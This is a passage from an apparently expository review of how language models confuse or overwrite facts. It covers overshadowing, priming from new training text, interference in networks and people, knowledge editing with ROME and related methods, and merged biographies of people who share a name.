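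We can work out how little. Suppose that a model uses the distinguishing tokens half the time, and otherwise answers from the shared wording, giving A with probability P/(P + 1). Then

RR = 0.5 + 0.5 × P/(P + 1)
HR = 0.5 × P/(P + 1)

and R goes from 0.48 at P = 10 to 0.50 at P = 100. The rates in the 2024 runs rose far more than that. So the extra frequent statements must have made the models rely less on the distinguishing tokens, which is what overshadowing means.

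The effect might not survive more training. At a ratio of 100:1, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B reached a rate of 100% after 40 passes through the data. They gave the frequent answer to the rare prompt as readily as to the frequent ones, although the correct rare statement was in their training set. In a linear memory with independent keys, training until the error is zero removes the influence of the counts, so their training had evidently stopped well short of that point. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting its data too exactly, raised the rate. Overshadowing may therefore mostly affect facts that a model has learned incompletely. These probably include many real facts, since they appear only a few times in the training text.

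The effect of L also has a rival explanation. The models learned to predict every token of a statement, not just the answer. When L is 100 and there is one distinguishing token, the answer is about one token in a hundred, so it has little influence on each update if training averages the error over tokens, as is usual. A longer statement could therefore weaken the learning of the rare answer even if nothing competed with it. But wording can also matter after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the box, it answered 50%. This is a single example, and it may be an extreme one because the familiar version of the puzzle is so common.

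### Random tokens and real people

The frequent group in these experiments consists of different facts that share an answer. In a sample from the location task, five statements have the answer "Dubai", including one about a composer who moved to Paris, and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" to every question of this form has learned a default, much like the "London" that tends to follow "was born in". The training set itself creates this stereotype, since random tokens carry none over from ordinary text.

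The resulting errors are closer to category guesses than to intrusions. To imitate the case of Ingrid Solberg and Astrid Solheim, a researcher would have to repeat one statement about Solheim's birthplace 100 times for each statement about Solberg's. Zhang and colleagues' setup is more like training a model on a hundred other glaciologists who all come from Tromsø. In the linear memory, many weak competitors with the same answer can together outweigh the right one, and these experiments are good evidence that something similar happens in transformers. They are weaker evidence that one well-known person displaces one similar but obscure person.

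L also measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. For the question "Where was Ingrid Solberg born?", L is the same whether the competitor is Solheim or a Brazilian footballer. The theory of overlapping keys predicts far more confusion with Solheim. Experiments with random tokens cannot test this prediction because the tokens have no related meanings.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that looks like a real conflation. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. They report no error rate for questions of this type.

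### The result on model size

According to the third line of the law, larger models overshadow more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare statements into frequent patterns. The claim conflicts with other studies of model size, and the group's own figures from 2024 give it uneven support:

| Model | Parameters | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
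|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6% | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
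| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3% | 100.0% | 90.6% |

The largest Pythia model is 17 times the size of the smallest, but their averages differ by only 4.8 points. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia model and scores 6.6 points higher, so the model family matters at least as much as size. At 10:1, the two largest Pythia models have the highest rates in the family, but at 100:1 the smallest has a higher rate than either.

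The Pythia and Phi-2 models also processed 16 statements per update, while GPT-J, Llama-2 and Mistral processed one. The larger models therefore made 16 times as many updates per pass, so it is impossible to tell from these runs how much of the difference in results is due to size. The 2025 runs included more small imbalances, where size may matter more, but they used the same batch sizes, according to the appendix.

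### One new fact that spreads

In overshadowing, old and frequent material crowds out rare material. A fact a model has just learned can also appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* by adding a single text to a model's training and then asking it about other things.

Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 1,320 short texts, called Outlandish. Each text contains or ends with one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements to stories with false facts to randomly ordered words. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. In a separate run for each text, they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches while a model was training on something else. They used models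 from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

After learning the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability grows on prompts about the same theme:

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

A ratio can be large even when the word remains rare. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, but the word will still hardly ever appear. When the researchers let the model write freely, however, the keyword did appear, and in some cases it replaced answers the model had been confident in.

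They then tested eight measurements that could be made before training to see which best predicted the spill. The best was the probability that the model already gave to the keyword in its new context. Texts usually spilled into other answers if this probability was below about one in a thousand, and spilled little if it was higher. The pattern held across all three model families. It is not an artefact of the ratio, at least among texts with the same keyword, because those texts share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 batches apart.

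The cause is still unknown. One guess is that surprising text forces larger changes to the weights, which then affect more answers. In PaLM 2, memory for the text and the amount of spill did grow together over the first five updates, but in Gemma and Llama they did not. Surprise alone may not be enough to cause much spill either. In an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a model learned a passage saying that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, then used "79" for mammals' running speed and for the distance they travel. A version of the passage with its words in random order caused much less spill, although its keywords must also have been hard to predict.

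Training on a text about vermilion affected other questions about colours far more than questions about countries or jobs, where a small effect remained. On the additive account of recall, training seems to have strengthened "vermilion" as an answer to colour questions in general, along with its link to joy. This intrusion can be traced to a single known text, which is rare in this field. But sand and joy are not similar, so the two questions share a relation rather than a subject.

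Sun and colleagues also trained models on two texts at once, always with keywords from different themes. Each text caused as much spill as it did when trained alone. This would be expected if competition depends on similarity, but a pair from the same theme, such as two colours, would have been a stronger test. The experiment measured only spill, not whether either text became harder to recall.

When the researchers put a text in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the link between how surprising the text was and how much it spilled over was much weaker. So this kind of interference comes mainly from knowledge stored in the model's weights, and tests that keep the studied material in the prompt would largely miss it.

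Two remedies reduced the spill while leaving memory for the text largely intact:

- *Stepping stones.* Gemini rewrote a text so that the surprising word came less abruptly. A claim that ripe bananas are vermilion first described them as "a bright red-orange color" and only then used the keyword. For the 48 texts that had spilled most, the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, but two other kinds of rewriting reduced the spill less.
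- *Discarding the largest changes.* After training, the researchers undid the 8% of parameter changes that were largest and kept the rest. In PaLM 2 the median priming score fell by 96%, and prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text did not get worse. They found this by accident and cannot explain it.

The success of the stepping stones suggests that surprise helps cause the spill, because the rewritten text kept the same claim but changed how predictable the keyword was. The second remedy is harder to fit into the theory, because if a fact and its spill came from exactly the same changes to the weights, it would be impossible to remove the spill and keep the fact.

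### Transfer and interference

The experiments described so far either mixed competing facts together or introduced a single new text. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, followed the classic studies of human memory more closely by giving people and neural networks the same two tasks in sequence and varying how similar the tasks were.

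In each task, 305 people learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular map in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise, so a person who noticed the rule could work out the winter position from the summer one. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared unannounced. For one group the angle stayed the same, for another it changed by 30° (the Near group), and for a third it changed by 180° (the Far group). After 120 trials with the new plants, everyone returned to the old ones and received no further feedback about winter. Each person was matched with a very small two-layer network that trained on the same trials in the same order.

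Holton and colleagues measured transfer by how well learners first did on the new plants, and interference by how often they applied the second rule to the old plants. Networks in the Near condition learned the second task quickly, but then used its rule for all the old plants. Networks in the Far condition learned it slowly, but went back to the first rule for the old plants without any interference. This happened because the hidden layers of the Near networks represented both sets of plants in the same plane, so changing the rule for one set changed it for the other. The Far networks represented the new plants in a second plane at right angles to the first.

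People showed the same pattern more weakly. Those in the Far group did worst on the new plants at first, and those in the Near group were more likely to misapply the second rule afterwards. This resembles the Skaggs-Robinson curve, in which interference is greatest at intermediate similarity, although three levels of similarity are too few to trace a curve. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in people and in a network when two tasks were similar but not identical.

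The measure records which rule a learner used, not how far off the answer was. Using the wrong rule puts a Near learner off by only 30°, but it would put a Far learner on the opposite side of the circle. Similar tasks may share a representation partly because sharing causes only small errors when the answers are nearly the same. Similar facts about people often don't have nearly the same answers. Bergen and Tromsø are both Norwegian cities, but Tromsø is not a nearly correct answer when the correct one is Bergen.

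The average for the Near group conceals two kinds of learner. Just under half of those who had learned the second task used its rule when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call them lumpers and the others splitters:

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on meeting the new plants | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Accuracy for a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 |
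| Accuracy for individual summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Correct about when they first saw each plant | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were better at everything that depends on a shared rule but worse at remembering individual plants. They also more often forgot which half of the experiment a plant had come from, a form of source misattribution. Changing the size of the starting weights produced both kinds of behaviour in networks. Networks with small starting weights built one compact representation and always used the second rule on the old plants. Networks with large starting weights kept their representations of the two sets of plants nearly at right angles and used the second rule on the old plants only 20% of the time. However, they were much worse at applying a rule to new cases.

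These results fit the idea that useful overlap between related concepts also causes some mix-ups. But they may not apply to language models, which are very different from these networks. The networks have two layers and no non-linear processing in the main experiment, and they learn a rule rather than arbitrary facts.

Architecture may also affect this trade-off. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reran the design in small recurrent networks, and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) used all 305 original trial sequences. Giving each task its own module made little difference when the starting weights were large. When they were small, similar tasks overlapped and dissimilar ones stayed apart in the modular networks, but not in a single network.

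### Strength, similarity and order

The random-token runs firmly support the prediction about strength. The two answers differ only in how many statements lead to each, so swapping the groups should reverse the errors. But strength depends on more than frequency. A text that Sun and colleagues presented a few dozen times could displace an answer the model had given with high confidence and had presumably learned from much more text. Recent or surprising material seems to have more influence than its share of the training data would suggest, so a researcher who predicts errors from counts alone will miss some of them.

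Shared wording, shared themes and similar rules each increased interference, as expected. But none of these experiments varied how much two people or works have in common while keeping the question and the frequencies fixed, which is what testing the prediction about Solberg and Solheim requires.

The order of learning affected the small networks much as predicted. In the Near condition, the old rule did not stop them from fully learning the second task, but the new rule entirely replaced the old one. Results were more mixed in people. Of the 202 people in the Near and Far groups, 28 kept using the first rule throughout the second task. Holton and colleagues excluded them when measuring interference, which was reasonable for their purpose but removed the people whose old learning had most disrupted their new learning.

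In the 2024 experiments by Sun, Miller and colleagues, language models forgot an outlandish passage quickly at first, but parts of it survived 10,000 further steps of training on unrelated material, in some cases when the models had seen the passage only 10 times. New material therefore seems to overwrite old material mainly when the two are alike. To test this directly, one could teach a language model the birthplaces of one group of people, then those of a second, closely similar group, and compare how much each set of facts impairs recall of the other.

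## Editing one fact and checking its neighbours

Researchers can use knowledge editing to change one fact in a trained model, then check whether its answers about similar people or places have changed too. If facts in the model overlap as they do in the linear memory, an edit should most affect the facts whose keys are closest to the edited fact's key.

### How ROME changes a fact

Many later editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats part of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The layer turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activations, which serves as the key, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the value. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, a researcher goes through four steps:

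1. *Pick a layer.* The researcher runs a sentence about the Space Needle through the model, then runs it again with random noise in the embeddings of the name, which usually spoils the answer. Restoring one hidden state at a time shows which of them bring "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. ROME therefore edits a middle layer.
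2. *Compute the key.* The researcher feeds the model texts that end in "Space Needle" and reads the neuron activations at the last token of the name. Earlier words change these slightly, so the key k_e is an average over 50 random openings.
3. *Choose a new value.* A search finds a vector v_e that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle remains a tower.
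4. *Apply the update.* The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ, with Λ = (v_e − W k_e) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

C is the sum of k kᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions that most keys share. The update is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers times one row. Multiplying W′ by k_e gives exactly v_e, and of all the matrices that do this, W′ adds the smallest squared error for the keys in the Wikipedia sample.

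In tests reported in *Everything is Editable* (2024), ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% when the edit was made at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject.

In the theory of linear memory, a key stood for a whole question. ROME's key stands only for a name, because a transformer processes text from left to right and usually hasn't reached the rest of the question when it processes the name. Every fact about the Space Needle therefore shares one key, and v_e has to encode all of them. This is a problem for MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit many facts at once. According to *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), two edits about the same subject require two different values for the same key, so fewer edits succeed. The success rate also falls as the keys in a batch get closer together.

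### What neighbourhood prompts measure

Specificity, also called locality, is the degree to which an edit leaves other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset measures it with neighbourhood prompts. For instance, after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, the researcher asks where the Louvre is. The model passes if it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "New York".

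*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this comparison and a second common measure, which checks the model's answer against the correct one. For example, an edited model should still name Hugo Weaving as the actor who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*.

Both measures can miss damage. The comparison covers only two answers, so a model that now puts the Louvre in London may still pass. The accuracy measure cannot detect harm to facts the model already got wrong. On zsRE, another common dataset, GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit.

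The choice of neighbours is a bigger problem for the study of interference. CounterFact picks subjects that share the edited subject's old answer, as the Louvre shares Paris with the Eiffel Tower, whether or not the model represents them in a similar way. In a test about birthplaces, Astrid Solheim would not count as a neighbour of Ingrid Solberg, because one comes from Tromsø and the other from Bergen. Yet an edit to Solberg's birthplace seems more likely to disturb the model's answer for Solheim than for anyone else.

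### How far an edit spreads

The update formula predicts the effect on any other fact. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, multiply the new matrix by another fact's key, k_j, and subtract the old value:

W′k_j − W k_j = Λ (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) = p(k_e, k_j) × (v_e − W k_e)

where

p(k_e, k_j) = (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

The neighbour's value moves in the same direction as the edited one, and p times as far. The coefficient p is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key that is perpendicular to it after accounting for C.

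Suppose that a researcher changes Solberg's birthplace to Oslo, and that the edit raises Oslo's score for her by 10 relative to every other city. For Solheim, Tromsø leads Oslo by 4 before the edit. If later layers simply read scores off the value, then:

- with p = 0.95, Oslo gains 9.5 for Solheim and overtakes Tromsø by 5.5
- with p = 0.05, Oslo gains 0.5 and Tromsø still leads by 3.5

Any p above 0.4 would give Solheim the wrong birthplace. Small overlaps can also add up. Ten edits with p = 0.05 that all favour Oslo would add 5 to its score, enough to overtake Tromsø. If the edits pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and their combined effect would typically be about a sixth of one full-strength edit (0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16). Hu, Cao and colleagues say that interference builds up linearly, which requires the edits to push in the same direction. When they kept editing GPT-J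 with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it no longer produced them.

To see how large p is in practice, they took 128 facts that all their models could complete and computed it for every pair, in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, with a few very large ones. These are some of the largest in the first layer:

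| Edited subject → neighbour | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Vladimir Bukovsky → Vladimir Mayakovsky | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud → Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov ↔ Nikolay Nekrasov (range over both directions) | 0.73–0.74 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.83–0.90 | 1.00 |
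| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 → Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.35 at most | 0.07 at most |

The two directions can differ because the denominator contains only the edited key.

Hu, Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models overlap less. Their measure is kurtosis, which is high when most values sit near the average and a few lie far from it. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size. But kurtosis describes only the shape of a distribution, so it would be the same if every p were ten times as large. The lists of the 20 largest values are easier to interpret. The 20th largest was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in Medium, 0.35 in Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. Moderate overlaps became rarer in the first layer, but the largest did not shrink, and in GPT-J seven pairs reached 1.00.

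### Shared meaning or a shared ending?

Mayakovsky was a poet and Bukovsky a Soviet dissident. Hu, Cao and colleagues write that the coefficient for the pair is above 0.95 in the first layer of all four models, though their tables include values as low as 0.87. They say that if an edit to this layer makes French Mayakovsky's native language, the model will also give French for Bukovsky, but they report no counts for such edits. They think the overlap arises because the two facts are closely related, since both men were native Russian speakers.

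The men also share a first name, but that is unlikely to be the cause, because Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud have different first names and overlap just as much. Shared meaning does not explain the overlap well either. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 come from rival companies and have less in common than two versions of Windows do, yet in GPT-J they are the pair that overlaps completely.

The two names in each pair at 1.00 end the same way. Some pairs share "-ovsky", "-baud", "-ov" or ".1", and the others are Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia, Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan, and the University of Washington in two different sentences. The researchers read each key at the last token of the name. In most transformers, attention runs before the MLP and can bring in information from earlier tokens. Meng and colleagues note that GPT-J runs the two in parallel, so its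 first MLP receives only the token at its own position. If two surnames end in the same token, their keys in that layer must be identical. GPT-2 runs attention first, which would explain why its values fall slightly short of 1. The next pair on GPT-J's list, at 0.13, is Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, which also share an ending but have little else in common.

The Mayakovsky case is therefore evidence about the effect of spelling in one early layer, but only weak evidence that models confuse people with similar lives. ROME usually edits GPT-J several layers later, where attention may already have combined the parts of a name.

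Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, give better evidence for shared meaning. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys in Llama-2 that resembled those of CounterFact subjects, excluding passages that contained the same subject token. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", the first name of Kobe Bryant, another basketball star. The BMW Z3 matched a passage ending in "Toyota Celica", another car. The names in each pair do not share an ending. But each match is the closest from a huge sample, so these examples show that such matches can occur, not that they are typical. The reported scores also lack the denominator of p, so they can't show how much an edit to Jordan would affect Bryant.

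Keys for the same subject can also differ too much. In the same study, rewording a subject's name generally cut the similarity of its key from 1.0 to below 0.4. ROME's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 100% to 61% when the name changed, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia".

*ALOE* (2026) describes this as an address problem. If an edit's address is too narrow, the edit misses other wordings of the same question. If it is too broad, the edit changes facts it should leave alone. Yan and colleagues widened the address by training a small add-on to bring a subject's different names together. Success on reworded names rose from 61% to 88% for names used to train the add-on, and from 63% to 76% for other names. Specificity, which measures whether other facts stay unchanged, fell from 96.1% to 94.6%.

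### When the edited subject is in the prompt

An edit can also do damage where keys do not overlap. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, ran two further tests on GPT-J after moving the Eiffel Tower to New York and making other edits of this kind. The relation test asks something else about the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour. The distraction test puts the sentence "Eiffel Tower is located in New York" before the question about the Louvre. The model passes each test if it prefers the true answer to the edited one:

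| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 82.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Neighbourhood with distraction | 62.0% | 30.4% | 30.6% | 39.8% |
| Other relations | 79.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 27.7% |

ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a later variant of MEMIT, all look nearly harmless on the usual neighbourhood test. But when the prompt includes the edited subject, they fail most of the time, and a model may even output "New York" as the Eiffel Tower's colour. In the relation test after editing with ROME, the edited answer had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer.

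The edit causes only part of the drop in scores on the distraction test. The false sentence alone lowered the unedited model's score by about 20 points, and editing with ROME lowered it by another 32.

The results make sense given how ROME works. The name "Eiffel Tower" produces the new value whatever the question is, so attention at the end of the prompt must filter it out when it is irrelevant. But the search for v_e favours a vector that attention will pick up. Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads focused much more on the edited subject after the edit, and that the edited answer became more likely as this shift grew (correlations of 0.53 and 0.55). The shift also appears to cause errors, since restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the edited answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

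They then added a penalty during editing that restrained the heads with the largest shifts. The penalty improved scores on the two tests by up to 131% and 296%, while edits succeeded only 0.19% less often.

Over-attention may be more than a side effect. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B before and after four kinds of editing, including ROME, and found that most of the support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that edits work because of over-attention. A mask that reduced it, trained on a small set of edits, restored the original answers to other edited facts, so the edits had hidden the old facts without erasing them.

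### Consequences an edit should have

Some changes to other facts are correct. If Lionel Messi joins a club in another country, his league and country of residence should change, while his mother should not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to separate the two. Using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, its six criteria are:

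| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are the new sibling's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
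| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for the methods that change weights was between 38% and 66%. After a ROME edit, models often got the consequences of the new fact wrong, especially for well-known subjects. GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

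The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined in three models. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or an evasive one such as "unknown".

Writing the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. For popular subjects in LLaMA, relation specificity was 78.0% with this method and 20.6% with ROME. In earlier tests, models also distinguished similar things more easily when the facts were in the prompt.

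A high p can reflect wanted or unwanted changes. If Prince and Prince Roger Nelson had a coefficient of 0.95, the edit would rightly affect both names because they refer to the same person, but the same value for two different people would be a fault. The coefficient measures only how far an edit spreads, so someone who knows the facts has to decide whether it should have spread.

### Facts that share a subject and a relation

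Editing is especially difficult when one question has several right answers. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which existed in both Europe and Asia. An edit that changes "Europe" to "Africa" may also replace "Asia". These facts have the same cue and different responses, like the word pairs in an AB-AC experiment, but here the model should keep both responses.

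Facts in the standard datasets often overlap. Of 10,000 CounterFact facts, all but 592 shared at least two elements with another fact. Most of these shared the relation and answer, which is less troublesome because the subjects differ. ROME and MEMIT did worse on CounterFact's overlapping facts than on the others.

SetKE edits all of a question's answers together. It pairs each new answer with one of the model's current predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then adjusts the weights to close the gaps. Wei and colleagues tested it on a new dataset in which every question had at least three answers:

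| Model and number of edits | Method | New answers learned | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 | ROME | 75.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 | SetKE | 95.9% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J, 7,500 | ROME | 80.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-J, 7,500 | SetKE | 90.1% | 53.8% |

SetKE was much better at teaching the new answers. On GPT-2 XL it barely helped preserve other facts, but on GPT-J it preserved considerably more of them than ROME did.

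All the methods became less effective as the number of answers per question grew. This looks like crowding, although the experiment measured how well models learned new facts, not how well they recalled old ones. The methods also became better at preserving other facts, which we would not expect from crowding.

### Protecting the neighbours

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change in GPT-J. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The second figure is far worse than the neighbourhood scores suggest, probably because the facts to preserve include other facts about the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to his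 team.

Unwanted changes were more common when the preserved facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, as the formula for p predicts, and also when the preserved facts were crowded together. Wanted changes were most frequent at moderate closeness. When keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, the edits interfered with each other. Huang and colleagues did not vary closeness, so these are correlations.

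Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the edit and its consequences together:

- It penalises large changes to a value, and penalises them more if the key lies close to that of a fact to preserve.
- It discourages very different new values for facts whose keys are close.
- It refuses the edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers.

On RippleEdits with Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7% for the best of the other methods and 36.1% for ROME. On a second measure of preserved facts, it scored 63.8%, compared with 49.7% for the best of the other methods. Its edits succeeded slightly less often, at 96.2% compared with 99.2%. JNO rejected 3.7% of the edits, but it still scored higher than the other methods on preservation when it had to make all of them.

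When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty on large changes, relation specificity fell from 72.4% to 56.1%. Close keys may have caused the damage, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect because they removed the whole penalty, not just the part that depends on closeness. Smaller edits might protect other facts however close their keys are.

MEGA, the method in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It alters the internal activations while the model answers, and only for prompts that a detector classifies as relevant. It did not protect neighbours better than weight editing. In Llama-2 7B, its specificity was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for ROME and 0.94 for MEMIT, and its relation specificity was 0.33, compared with 0.53 for ROME.

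### What an edit reveals about an unedited model

Researchers can compute p without editing anything, since it depends only on the model's existing keys. It could therefore help to explain ordinary errors. If overlapping keys cause conflations, the model should swap birthplaces more often for pairs of people with a high p in the layers that recall facts than for equally famous pairs with a low p. These studies measured overlap or the damage from an edit, but none compared either with the mistakes an unedited model makes.

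*Knowledge in Superposition* also shows that two facts can overlap completely in one layer without producing an error. Hu, Cao and colleagues chose their 128 facts because every model completed them correctly. GPT-J, for example, attributed Windows 8.1 to Microsoft and Mac OS X 10.1 to Apple, although the two had a coefficient of 1.00 in its first layer. Other layers must have separated them.

The linear memory shows how an edit can create a new confusion. Once trained to zero error, it returns the right birthplace for both Solberg and Solheim, even when their keys are close. ROME then changes Solberg's value in a single step. It limits the average disturbance across a sample of keys, but it does not check Solheim's answer or correct it afterwards. In ordinary training, a later mention of Solheim's birthplace could fix the error.

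Edits are also unusually large. Yan and colleagues show that the new value must differ from the old one by enough to erase the old answer's lead and put the new answer ahead. The change that reaches a neighbour is p times this difference, so an overlap too small to matter in normal use may be enough to change an answer after an edit. Ordinary training on a surprising text can also affect other answers, but it does so through many small updates spread over the whole network.

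We can probably learn least about natural mistakes from over-attention. ROME searches for a vector that will make the model give one particular answer, and attention then picks up that vector even when the question is about something else. When a model learns a fact from ordinary text, it also trains on text about the subject's other attributes, which should keep that fact from dominating answers about them. Before editing, Wang and colleagues' GPT-J preferred the true answer in about 80% of the relation tests, so the edit caused most of the later failures.

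## Mix-ups observed in finished models

Language models also mix people up when nobody has edited their weights or trained them on competing facts. A simple way to provoke this is to ask about a name that several people share, as Chiang and Lee did in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024). They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. All five are long out of date, but the study shows how true statements about different people can combine into a false biography.

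### One life made from several

Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name had 4.6 articles on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and the model had to write a biography using only those passages. Each passage came with its article's title, which sometimes included a label such as "(swimmer)".

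Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a man of the same name known for American football. A reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties. Another biography began with John Hemming, a historian of the Incas, then gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

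Both texts score 100% on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy. It splits a text into short statements, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Since it checks each statement separately, it cannot detect that two of them are true of different people. Chiang and Lee's own measure, D-FActScore, works in four steps:

1. Split the text into short statements.
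2. Group the statements that a reader with no prior knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Link each group to the Wikipedia article that fits it best.
4. Check each statement against that article only.

The score is then

D-FActScore = statements that their group's article supports / all statements

Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley contains ten true statements, seven about the swimmer and three about another man of that name. Its FActScore is 10/10. If the biography reads as the life of one man, all ten statements form a single group, which best fits the swimmer, so the D-FActScore is 7/10. If it explains that there were two men and keeps their facts separate, the statements form two groups and the D-FActScore is 10/10. The gap between the two measures is therefore the share of statements that are true of someone, but not of the person the reader has in mind. The Hemming biography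 has a D-FActScore of 71%.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
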